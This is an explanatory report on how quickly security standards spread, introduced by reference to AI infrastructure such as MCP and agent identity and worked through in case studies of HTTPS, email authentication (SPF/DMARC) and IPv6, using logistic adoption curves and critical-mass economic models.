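# How Fast New Security and Governance Standards for AI Infrastructure Are Adopted

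## What it means to adopt a standard, and how speed is measured

A technical standard is a published set of rules that many parties can follow, so that equipment and software from different makers work together or reach the same level of safety. Some standards come from formal bodies, and others become standard because enough people use them. A protocol is a standard for how two systems exchange messages. Artificial intelligence now depends on much shared infrastructure: chips, data centres, protocols that connect AI programs to outside tools, and systems for identifying those programs. Engineers and regulators are writing security and governance rules for all of it. These rules will protect people only once they are followed, and adoption has taken decades for several of the internet's security standards.

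Different people do the work of adoption at each layer. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by calling other software. The most widely used protocol for those calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. When MCP's security rules change, the programmers behind tens of thousands of tool servers may have to change their code. Agent identity, meaning ways for a website or company to tell which agent is calling and on whose behalf, is at an earlier stage. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) mentions a concept paper on agent identity from an initiative at NIST, the US standards institute, but a concept paper comes well before a standard. In data centres, auditors certify operators against ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security. At the level of whole organisations, ISO/IEC 42001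 covers managing AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act relies on European technical standards called harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites these standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

### From specification to removal

A standard starts as a specification, a text exact enough for independent developers to build compatible products from it. Manufacturers and developers then build it into the products they sell or give away. Operators deploy it, which can mean turning on a setting or replacing all the equipment in a building. Some operators later enforce it, and the last step is removing the old version. Adoption has three levels. A system supports a standard if it can follow it, uses the standard if it does follow it, and enforces the standard if it rejects systems that don't.

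Many standards never get past the early stages of adoption. In the 1980s two international bodies designed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full family of network protocols, as the official competitor to TCP/IP, the protocols that run today's internet. The European Community and IBM both endorsed OSI. But the committees set out to complete the specifications before working products existed, and as Bucknall and colleagues recount, compromises between members made the result so complex that makers struggled to build products that worked together. Meanwhile, TCP/IP had a growing installed base (the equipment, software and habits that already depend on a standard), and by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran on TCP/IP.

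A network can replace an old protocol all at once. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its original protocol and ran only TCP/IP. Engineers call this a flag day. Thaler (2017) considers flag days impractical once a large number of parties must move, in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, written for the committee that advises on the internet's architecture. The alternative is coexistence, in which operators run the old and new versions side by side for a while, then deprecate the old one (advise against its use) and finally remove it. This is easiest when the new version is backward compatible (still works with old systems), because each party can then move when it suits them.

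While an old and a new mechanism coexist, operators pay to maintain both, and the old one may keep spreading. With security standards, an attacker can also choose the weaker mechanism, or pretend not to support the stronger one and so force a connection back to the weaker. A security standard can therefore be very widely used without delivering much of its benefit until the old mechanism is removed.

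Removing an old version of a standard tends to be slow. Version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, replaced versions 1.0 and 1.1 in 2008, but *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) did not formally retire them until March 2021. Such a document does not itself disable the old versions on any server. Planners can tie removal to a date, as US regulators did when they ended analogue television broadcasts in June 2009, or to a condition, such as use of the old version falling below some level. Thaler prefers conditions for the internet, where nobody can impose a timetable on everyone. Some replacements are not meant to eliminate the old version. The designers of HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's basic protocol, expected its predecessor to remain in use alongside it.

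### Why figures for the same standard disagree

Honest estimates of how long a standard took to spread can differ widely, partly because they count from different starting dates. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, dates from 1995 if counted from the first published specification and from 1998 if counted from the revised one. For DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, the choice is between 1997 and 2005. Bucknall and colleagues use the later date in both cases. Counting from the early date includes the years spent repairing a design that was not ready, while counting from the later date measures how quickly people adopted a workable one. Using the early date for one standard and the late date for another can create a spurious difference of eight years.

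The choice of denominator affects measured adoption even more. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann, 2025) compares several measures of IPv6. Nearly 50% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in 2025, but IPv6 carried only about 8% of traffic at AMS-IX in Amsterdam, one of the largest points where networks exchange traffic. Google's figure describes connections to one very well-equipped company, while the exchange carries traffic between many kinds of networks. Only 12.6% of the top 100,000 websites worked fully without the older IPv4 addresses, because many sites that are reachable over IPv6 load images, scripts or advertisements from servers that are not. *Measuring IPv6 Adoption* (Czyz, Allman and colleagues, 2014) had already compared twelve measures and found that they differed by up to a factor of about a hundred.

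Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann also recorded traffic at five homes in the Los Angeles area, all with IPv6 available. In the three homes with the most traffic, IPv6 carried 68%, 64% and 12% of external traffic by volume. The share depended largely on which services the residents used, since some large video and download services had moved to IPv6 and others had not. In one home, the share dropped during a university holiday, when the residents were away and mostly background traffic remained. These measurements show that a home can support IPv6 but use it for little of its traffic, though five homes in one area are too few to represent the world.

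A standard's share of traffic can be higher than its share of websites. The security company F5 found that 25% of the top million websites did not support TLS 1.3, the current version of web encryption. Yet TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on data from the network company Cloudflare, puts TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol with the same encryption built in, at 93.89% of web traffic. The two measurements cover different populations and probably different dates, but the higher traffic share makes sense because a small number of big sites carry most traffic and big sites had upgraded. Traffic is the better measure of how much communication is protected, and site counts of how many organisations remain exposed.

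Email shows the gap between publishing a rule and enforcing it most clearly. A standard called SPF lets the owner of a domain name list the servers that may send its mail. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 60.2% of the top million domains, and on 79.3% of those set up to receive mail. A companion standard, DMARC, lets the owner tell recipients to quarantine mail that fails the checks, reject it, or take no action. According to EasyDMARC (2026), 52.1% of the top 1.8 million domains publish a DMARC record. DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found one on 30.4% of a broader set of 5.5 million domains. Both companies have a commercial interest in email security, but the difference between their figures is roughly as expected, because *Lazy Gatekeepers* also found higher use among the most popular domains.

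A domain can publish a DMARC record without asking for protection. In DMARCguard's data, 42.0% of the domains with a record ask recipients to quarantine or reject failing mail, or 12.8% of all domains scanned. In an article for RIPE Labs, Artem Berezin found that 46.9% of 458,467 domains with a record apply such a policy to all their mail, a share that had slipped slightly in the previous month. Berezin's explanation is that Google and Yahoo, which began to require DMARC of bulk senders in 2024, asked only for a record, and many domain owners did no more than that. The two firms are gatekeepers, parties whose decisions change what many others must do, and what they required seems to have determined how far adoption went.

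### The S-shaped curve

Over time the share of adopters often traces an S: slow growth, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where s is the share of adopters at time t, t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half, and r is the growth rate per year. On this curve the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year, namely e^r. At 10% adoption the ratio is 1 to 9 and at 90% it is 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/r years. With r = 0.4 that is 11 years.

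The formula can also be used to estimate r from observed adoption. EasyDMARC's share of domains with a DMARC record rose from 47.7% in 2025 to 52.1% in 2026, which implies that r is about 0.18 and that adoption takes roughly 25 years to go from 10% to 90%. This estimate is rough because it uses only two data points from one company's list, and it assumes that every domain will eventually publish a record. If a standard levels off at 60%, it reaches nine tenths of its final adoption at 54%, and a forecast that assumes 100% will be badly wrong about the later years.

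The same adoption curve can give several answers to how long adoption took. *The 'b's' Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that common rules for dating the fast phase use different percentages of the final level. For r = 0.4, the fast phase lasts 11 years if measured from 10% to 90%, and 8.7 years from 15% to 85%. A third rule, which marks the points where growth speeds up and slows down most sharply, covers 21% to 79% and gives 6.6 years. None of these figures includes the time before takeoff, and climbing from 1% to 10% on the same curve takes another six years.

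Outside requirements can also raise adoption abruptly. Berezin notes a visible step in DMARC publication when the Google and Yahoo requirement arrived, which a smooth curve fitted to the years before would have missed. The logistic formula describes a mostly completed transition well, but it is a weak forecast for one still at 3%, because at that stage it is unclear whether adoption will ever rise steeply.

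### Incentives and critical mass

Much of the slow start has to do with who pays and who benefits. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad design, above all when the person guarding a system doesn't suffer if it fails. Their best-known example is cash-machine fraud. US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their system was secure and the customer was mistaken. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff grew careless when they knew complaints would not be taken seriously.

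Similar reasoning explains why security often comes late. A person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk but not to stop their computer from attacking somebody else's. Buyers cannot easily tell secure from insecure software, so they will not pay extra for security. A company building a new platform needs outside developers to make products for it, and strict security makes that harder, so Anderson and Moore expect such companies to neglect security until they have won their market.

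Shared standards add a further difficulty, since the benefit to each party depends on how many others have adopted. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, built a model of this. Each user compares a fixed cost with a benefit that never shrinks as others join. In a simplified, straight-line version, a party adopts when

a + b·s ≥ c

where a is the benefit of adopting alone, b is the benefit that comes from others' adoption, s is the share who have adopted and c is the cost.

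If, purely for illustration, a = 2, b = 10 and c = 6, the first party would pay 6 to gain 2, so it waits, and everyone else waits for the same reason. The benefit equals the cost when 40% have adopted (2 + 4 = 6), and this share is the critical mass. Above it, adoption continues without outside pressure. Below it, no one adopts, even though universal adoption would give each party 12 for a cost of 6. Halving the cost to 3 lowers the threshold to 10%. Keeping the cost at 6 but charging non-adopters a penalty of 4 lowers it to zero. Ozment and Schechter draw the benefit as a logarithmic curve, on which early adopters add more than late ones, so the threshold comes sooner than on a straight line to the same maximum.

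Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, found a similar threshold by simulating the adoption of secure versions of BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. The simulation started with a chosen group of early adopters. In each round, other networks adopted the secure version if the immediate benefit exceeded the cost, and the rounds continued until no more joined. Every network adopted it when the cost was below a certain level, but almost none joined the early adopters when the cost was higher. Chan and colleagues warn against reading their results as predictions of real costs. Still, the pattern suggests that a cost reduction can lead to widespread adoption if it brings the cost below the threshold, and have almost no effect if it doesn't.

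Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles that contribute to c into practical ones, such as computing overhead and disrupted service, and economic ones, such as everyone waiting for everyone else. They argue that both get worse in a retrofit, when engineers add security to a system already in wide use. The secure version must then compete with an insecure one that people already have, and users accustomed to the old price may refuse to pay more, even if they would have paid the higher price at the outset.

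Ozment and Schechter describe six ways past the threshold. Two of them are mandates, meaning legal, contractual or procurement rules that require adoption.

| Strategy | How it works | Example in Ozment and Schechter |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalises everyone who does not adopt | None for the internet, where no government reaches every user |
| Partial mandate | Obliges one group to adopt, ideally enough to bring in the rest | Card companies required online merchants to encrypt web connections |
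| Bundling | Combines the standard with something that early adopters want | Proposed records for authenticating email, alongside DNSSEC |
| Subnetwork adoption | Gives one organisation enough internal benefit to move alone | Companies bought fax machines to link their own offices |
| Coordination | Gets a group to adopt together | A technology consortium of financial firms |
| Subsidy | Lowers the cost of adopting | The US government paid for free DNSSEC software |

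By 2006, these strategies had produced mixed results. The card companies' rule made encryption common among merchants and banks, but did not raise adoption across the rest of the web past the threshold. SSH, a secure way to log in to distant computers, did better. It worked much like the commands it replaced, and an organisation that switched got nearly the whole benefit at once on its own machines. Anderson and Moore count IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, as a similar success. Ozment and Schechter are less impressed, because companies used IPsec for private connections to their own servers, which did little to spread it elsewhere. A large benefit from adopting alone gets a standard started, but does not guarantee that it spreads beyond the organisations' own systems.

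Authentication, or checking who is calling, is a harder case than encryption because a recipient who gets an unsigned message cannot tell whether it is a forgery or comes from an honest sender who has not adopted signing. Accepting unsigned messages loses most of the benefit of checking, but rejecting them cuts off everyone who has yet to adopt. In the illustrative numbers above, if cutting off all non-adopters would cause a loss of 5, and proportionately less as their share shrinks, the threshold for enforcing rises from 40% to 60%. Ozment and Schechter propose a trustworthy public list of adopters, so that recipients can be strict with those senders and lenient with the rest. DMARC records do something close to this for email, and the figures above suggest that many domain owners still hesitate to ask for strictness.

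Parties differ in what they gain or lose by adopting, but the straight-line version treats them as alike. Ozment and Schechter's general model gives each user a separate cost and benefit, and some users lose by adopting even when the group as a whole gains. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but the gains are often spread too thinly to collect. Losers will resist a mandate that does not cover their costs. Thaler adds that these costs include staff training, billing systems and legal work, which engineers tend to leave out. The straight-line version also omits expectations, since its parties respond to what others have already done. In an earlier model by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, which Ozment and Schechter discuss, identical firms that know each other's situation always switch to a better standard, and they fail to switch only when unsure what the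 others will do. If that is even partly right, a credible announcement can speed adoption before any cost has changed.

Ozment and Schechter expected the subsidies, bundling and partial mandates of the time to get DNSSEC widely adopted among those who would benefit from it, though they would not say how fast. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in the single digits, in percentage terms. Either the incentives never reached the threshold for adoption, or the model leaves out part of how people decide whether to adopt.

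Ozment and Schechter's model misses that many people never decide whether to adopt. Schneier (2006), in *Economics and Information Security*, reports a finding from the workshop where they presented the model: better-educated owners of wireless networks were no more likely to secure them, and the best predictor of security was the router's factory setting. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann found something similar among cloud customers. All the large providers offered IPv6, but customers used it much more where it was easy to turn on. That is a correlation, and providers differ in other ways, but it suggests that adoption depends on the people who choose the default settings as well as on the users whose costs and benefits the model adds up.

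## HTTPS: encrypting the web

Web encryption has gone the furthest of the earlier transitions, and researchers have measured it closely. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything as readable text. Anyone on the path between a browser and a website, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's wireless network, can read or change a page. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted TLS connection, which stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic and lets the browser check that it has reached the right server (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, 2017). An eavesdropper can often still see which site a person visits and how much data passes. A site that uses HTTPS can also be fraudulent, and by some measures more than half of phishing sites used it by 2019 (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019).

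A browser checks a server's identity using a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files, and browser makers decide which authorities their browsers trust.

### Two decades of encrypting payments

Netscape, then the leading browser maker, introduced HTTPS in about 1994, using its own encryption protocol, SSL. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, took over SSL, renamed it TLS and published it as RFC 2246 in 1999. It published HTTPS itself as RFC 2818 in 2000. Browsers could use HTTPS from early on, but most websites didn't offer it. Until the mid-2010s, websites used encryption mainly for logins and for payments, where card companies required it.

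A site owner who wanted HTTPS first had to choose a certificate authority, generate a key, fill in a signing request and prove control of the domain name. The authority could take days to respond. The owner then had to configure the server with the new certificate and the chain of other certificates needed to verify it, usually by copying commands from a tutorial. The certificate expired after about a year, and the owner had to repeat the process.

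Publishers also had to change their pages. A typical page loads images, scripts and advertisements from many places, and browsers block scripts that arrive over HTTP on an HTTPS page. Felt and colleagues counted 262 requests to 41 different sources on the *Washington Post*'s front page. Such a publisher could not switch cleanly until its suppliers had switched. In terms of the critical-mass model, adopting HTTPS becomes easier as others adopt it, but a site gets most of the benefit, a protected connection to its own visitors, as soon as it switches.

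In mid-2015, the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain and $766 for one covering all its subdomains. Aas and colleagues, who collected these prices, founded a free competitor, but they took the prices from the sellers' own websites. Processor load had been an earlier concern, but modern software had made it negligible in typical uses, leaving money and labour as the remaining concerns.

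The evidence that HTTPS took considerable work to set up and maintain is fairly strong. Usability studies that Aas and colleagues cite found that administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, even when the authority issued it immediately. A 2013 survey found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them. Expired certificates trigger browser warnings that drive visitors away, so an owner who forgot to renew could end up worse off than one who had never tried HTTPS.

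Price was only part of the reason for the delay. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, although it charged to revoke them. The fee became a problem in 2014, when a serious flaw called Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys. StartCom's customers also had to install their certificates by hand, and most of the web stayed unencrypted.

### The changes of 2014 to 2018

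In the mid-2010s, people learned how often third parties were interfering with ordinary web traffic. Verizon was adding tracking identifiers to its mobile customers' web requests, and a Chinese system called the Great Cannon was inserting attack code into unencrypted traffic. Both worked even on pages that held nothing secret, which weakened the argument that only banks and shops needed HTTPS.

Google acted first. In August 2014 it began to count HTTPS in a site's favour in search results, though it called this a very lightweight signal. Felt and colleagues say the change should, in theory, encourage sites that care about their ranking to adopt HTTPS, but they do not estimate its effect.

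In June 2015 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-15-13, which required every US federal website to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. The requirement did not apply outside the government. Its direct effect on everyday browsing must have been small, since only one of the 100 popular sites that Google was tracking at the time, the National Institutes of Health site, was federal. The memorandum may have mattered more as an example, but that is hard to measure.

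Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It issued free certificates automatically through a new protocol called ACME. The site owner installs a program on the server, and the program requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, typically a value that the program must publish at a particular address on the site. Finding the value there confirms that the requester controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The program can install the certificate and later renew it in the same way. The IETF published ACME as RFC 8555 in 2019, so other authorities can use it too.

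Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal, since few would want to do it by hand every quarter. Free certificates and automation also depended on each other. An authority can afford to give away millions of certificates only if no employee has to handle them.

Many site owners never used the software themselves. Around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services. About half the domains with its certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies offer to customers. Aas and colleagues attribute 34% of the names on its certificates to large providers that set up HTTPS automatically for every customer. These providers made the decision for site owners, much as router makers did for the owners of home wireless networks.

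Browser makers meanwhile began reserving new features for HTTPS. Chrome stopped giving HTTP pages a visitor's location in April 2016, and allowed only HTTPS sites to send push notifications or work offline. Ozment and Schechter call this bundling, and it gave commercial sites a reason to switch to HTTPS that had little to do with security.

Browsers then began warning users about HTTP pages. In September 2016, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016) that from January 2017 Chrome would label HTTP pages as not secure if they collected passwords or card numbers. Google also said it planned to label every HTTP page eventually. Felt and colleagues note that Firefox introduced a similar warning in early 2017. Chrome extended its label to all HTTP pages in 2018.

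HTTPS adoption rose on every measure over these years, but the measures differ widely. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the longest series, Google's count of Chrome page loads. ISRG (2019), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, gives a worldwide figure for page loads.

| What was counted | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic on one Japanese network link | about 20% (January 2014) | about 40% (January 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
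| Page loads in Chrome, range across operating systems | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (around 2020) | Thompson and colleagues |
| Page loads worldwide | 39% (2015) | over 80% (2019) | ISRG |
| 100 top sites, HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Top million sites, HTTPS available | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Top million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

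"By default" means that a site sends visitors to HTTPS even if they ask for HTTP. (Felt and colleagues give the last figure as 10% in their results but 17% in their discussion.) As with TLS 1.3, the count of sites lagged well behind actual use. In early 2017, HTTPS looked rare in a list of a million sites, but more than half of desktop browsing already used it.

On the logistic curve from the previous section, the rise in the share of Chrome pages loaded over HTTPS between 2015 and 2020 implies a growth rate r of roughly 0.8 to 1, and about five years to go from 10% to 90%. That is several times faster than DMARC. But the total adoption time depends heavily on the starting date. HTTPS took about 25 years to reach nearly all browsing if counted from Netscape's first version, or 20 if counted from RFC 2818.

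### How far the effects can be separated

The changes overlapped, and no one ran an experiment in which only some sites got free certificates or faced warnings. Some evidence still helps separate the effects of each change.

Let's Encrypt's certificates can account directly for only a small part of the rise in page loads over HTTPS, which was tens of percentage points between 2015 and 2019. They protected 0.44% of new secure connections by users of Firefox's test version in March 2017 and 3.7% in September 2019. Let's Encrypt had a much larger effect on the number of sites with HTTPS. In January 2019, about 35% of top-million sites with HTTPS used it, but only 5% of those in the top thousand did. Most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, but among a group of 94,000 that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019, 75% had already used another authority's certificate. For that 75%, Let's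 Encrypt saved money and work but did not introduce encryption.

Felt and colleagues attribute the large sites' move to HTTPS to growing public demand and to browser features reserved for HTTPS, and the small sites' move to Let's Encrypt and the publishing platforms. These are the judgements of people at Google, Mozilla and Cisco who were promoting HTTPS themselves, and one of them, Richard Barnes, also helped build Let's Encrypt. Still, this difference between large and small sites is consistent with the connection data, which come from a different source.

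The effect of Chrome's warnings is harder to assess. HTTPS by default nearly doubled among the top 100 sites over a year that fell mostly before Chrome displayed its first warning, in January 2017. But Google had announced the warning four months earlier, which gave sites with login pages reason to prepare. Among the top million sites, the share offering HTTPS grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month from April to October 2016, and by about 1.7 points a month from then until February 2017. The announcement could explain that acceleration, but so could hosting companies turning on Let's Encrypt for their customers during the same months.

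Pressure from global companies did not produce the same level of HTTPS use in every country. Search ranking, free certificates and browser features were much the same everywhere, yet in February 2017 HTTPS made up 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could not explain the gap, but wondered whether old infrastructure at popular local sites, different laws on cryptography, or less concern about privacy might be responsible.

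Browser makers and large sites seem responsible for most of the growth in encrypted browsing, and Let's Encrypt for much of the growth in the number of encrypted sites. The search signal and the federal mandate probably helped, but nobody has shown by how much. These contributions are not fully separate, because Google could not have put a warning on every HTTP page in 2018 without serious complaint if small sites had still needed to pay $178 a year and spend an hour entering unfamiliar commands.

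In 2017, Felt and colleagues expected desktop browsing to be largely HTTPS within two years, which was about right. They also thought that the many small sites would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough.

### The remaining few per cent

Growth in Chrome's figures nearly stopped after about 2020. Thompson and colleagues put HTTPS at 95% of page loads on Windows and 84% on Linux in October 2025. Many of the page loads without HTTPS went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router or a company's internal site. No authority can issue an ordinary certificate for an address like 192.168.0.1, because thousands of networks use the same one and nobody owns it. Excluding private addresses, the figures were 98% on Windows, nearly 97% on Linux and over 99% on Android and Mac.

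Some of the remaining HTTP traffic on the public web is invisible to users. Many companies still have old HTTP addresses that immediately redirect to an HTTPS page. The visitor sees only the secure page, but an attacker can intercept the first request and send the browser somewhere else. A site can prevent this on later visits by using HSTS, which tells browsers to use only HTTPS from then on, but in February 2017 only 3% of the top million sites did so. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads and found that for many the change was not especially hard but had never received attention.

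Google responded by making Chrome require the user's permission before opening a public site over HTTP. Chrome had tried HTTPS first for typed addresses since 2021, and had offered the stricter permission requirement as an optional setting since 2022. Google turned that setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion users who had opted in to extra protection, and in October for everyone. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the "Not secure" label had not been enough: people overlook it, it never appears during a quick redirect, and it appears only after the data has been exposed.

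Chrome's permission prompt for insecure sites comes close to enforcing HTTPS, although users can click through it or turn it off. Google could introduce it because it now appears rarely. In early rollout data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). In early 2017 the same prompt would have interrupted people constantly, and many would have learned to ignore it. Google also exempted private addresses, and Chrome does not repeat the prompt for a site the user visits at least every two weeks.

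Site owners who object tend to run old sites. In Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), a blogger with a large archive complains that HTTPS is "a viral format", since everything a page includes, directly or indirectly, must use it too. The blogger could easily convert new posts but not years of old ones, and doubts that Google would stop there. Google argues that any HTTP request gives an attacker a way in, however dull the page. Both points are reasonable. The owner of an archive has to do the converting while its visitors get the protection, which is the mismatch that Anderson and Moore described. Nobody has offered to pay for converting pages that few people read, so some will probably stay on HTTP.

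### Certificates that last 47 days

The rules for certificates are changing too, and this time the pressure falls on sites that already use HTTPS. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, voted in April 2025 to shorten their maximum lifetime in stages. Scott Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* gives the dates:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
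|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The ballot text in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) also cuts how long a certificate authority may reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. By 2029, nearly every renewal will therefore need a new check. The first stage took effect on schedule.

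Short lifetimes limit the damage when somebody steals a key. An authority can revoke a certificate, but some browsers and other programs never check for revocation, so they accept a stolen certificate until it expires. Short lifetimes also make manual renewal impractical. A 47-day certificate needs replacing about eight times a year, so an organisation that had 1,000 certificates and spent an hour on each renewal would need about 7,800 hours a year, or roughly four full-time employees. Automating renewal with ACME or something similar keeps the extra work small. Let's Encrypt's 90-day certificates already meet the 2027 limit, and in 2019 only 2.2% of top-million sites using them had let one expire, compared with 3.9% of all top-million sites with HTTPS. Sites that automate now will also find it easier to switch to quantum-resistant certificates.

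Few certificate authorities resisted, although they bear some of the cost. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) records that 25 of the 30 that voted were in favour. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, thought the last step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and feared that sites which failed to automate might go back to HTTP. *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, published by AppViewX, which sells certificate-management software, quotes TWCA's reasoning that browsers showed only a subtle warning for an HTTP site but a much more alarming one for an expired certificate. That was a fair description in April 2025, but Chrome's new prompt has since made a return to HTTP less attractive. The prompt will not help site owners who have no one to set up the automation.

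## IPv6: replacing the internet's addresses

Every device on the internet needs an IP address, a number that networks use to deliver data to it. Engineers designed IPv6 in the 1990s to replace the older system, IPv4, which has too few addresses. A network gains little from adopting IPv6 until almost everyone else has adopted it too, whereas a website that adopts HTTPS protects its own visitors immediately. Meanwhile, a cheap workaround has kept IPv4 usable.

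### Why the addresses ran short

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, recalls in *IPv6* (2012) that the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, had also outgrown its addresses. Its first protocol used 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines, until the network switched all at once to the 32-bit version on the "flag day" of 1983.

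By 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected the blocks of addresses that suited mid-sized organisations to run out in 1994. The IETF delayed the shortage by matching the size of each block more closely to each network's needs. In 1994 it chose a successor, IPv6, which Huston (2025) describes in *How We Measure* as "just IP, with larger addresses". IPv6 is designed with 128-bit addresses and few other changes.

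Even that small change meant that a machine with only IPv4 could not communicate directly with a machine that had only IPv6. The transition therefore requires every network and device to add IPv6 while keeping IPv4, an arrangement called dual stack, before operators turn IPv4 off. A network that turns IPv4 off early loses contact with machines that have not yet added IPv6, unless it pays for equipment that translates between the two protocols.

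An early adopter had to run both IPv4 and IPv6, and its connections were no faster or safer than before. In the critical-mass model, adopting alone brought almost no benefit. Huston (2020) points out in *Technology Adoption in the Internet* that the first networks to add IPv6 can't stop paying for IPv4 until the last ones have added IPv6 too.

For years almost nobody adopted IPv6, because software developers, operating-system makers and internet providers each had little reason to support it before the others did. Operating-system makers added support first, but their users' computers then had to send IPv6 data inside IPv4 packets across networks that supported only IPv4. Of two automatic methods for doing this, 6to4 failed in 20–30% of attempts and Teredo in about 40%. According to Huston's *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024), these failures damaged the reputation of IPv6 itself.

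### Sharing and trading the old addresses

The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and the North American registry's pool ran out in September 2015. As addresses ran low, networks turned to network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one address. Engineers had instead expected the shortage to force a move to IPv6.

A home router with NAT gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a device opens a connection, the router replaces the private address with its own public one and uses the connection's 16-bit port number to keep track of which device opened it, so that it can pass the replies back. Internet and mobile providers do the same for many customers at once. *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026) estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share some 3 billion addresses.

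NAT spread so easily mainly because a network can install it without waiting for anyone else. Its drawback is that an outside machine cannot normally start a connection to a device behind it. That hardly matters for browsing or watching videos, where the user's device always starts the connection. Websites can share addresses too, because a browser opening a TLS connection names the site it is requesting, so a hosting company can put many sites behind one address.

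Networks that still need more IPv4 addresses can buy them from others. Huston gives typical prices from one broker's sales:

| Period | Price per IPv4 address |
|---|---|
| Before 2016 | just under $10 |
| 2019 to mid-2020 | $20–25 |
| End of 2021 | $45–60 |
| End of 2023 | $26–40 |
| Around the start of 2026 | $22 on average |

Huston suspects that Amazon, the largest buyer, stocked up on addresses for its cloud customers while prices were rising, and that prices fell once the big data-centre companies had enough. If ten devices share an address, today's price is about $2.20 per device, paid once, plus the cost of the NAT equipment, so saving that money is a weak incentive to rebuild a network.

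IPv6 adoption has also made it cheaper for other networks to wait. Most applications prefer IPv6 where both systems are available, so a network that adds IPv6 needs fewer IPv4 addresses for its remaining traffic, which eases the shortage for networks that have not adopted it. Huston counts this among the reasons for the falling price of IPv4 addresses. The critical-mass model leaves out this effect because in it the benefit of adopting never shrinks as others join.

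### From under 1% to half of Google's users

Huston's team at APNIC Labs measures IPv6 use through online adverts containing a script that asks the viewer's browser to fetch an item available only over IPv6. By this measure, the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. New mobile networks accounted for much of the rise. The extra cost of running IPv4 and IPv6 together had made it impractical on 3G networks, but 4G removed that cost. In 2017 Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator in India, deployed IPv6 on a large scale and prompted its main competitors to follow.

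Growth then nearly stopped in 2018 and again in 2020, when fewer than a quarter of users were on IPv6. Chinese providers began large deployments in late 2018, which helped end the first stall. In the United States, the share stayed roughly level from mid-2019 until at least late 2024. A logistic curve drawn through the 2012 and 2018 figures reaches 50% by mid-2020 and 90% by early 2024, but the actual figure in April 2026 was 42%.

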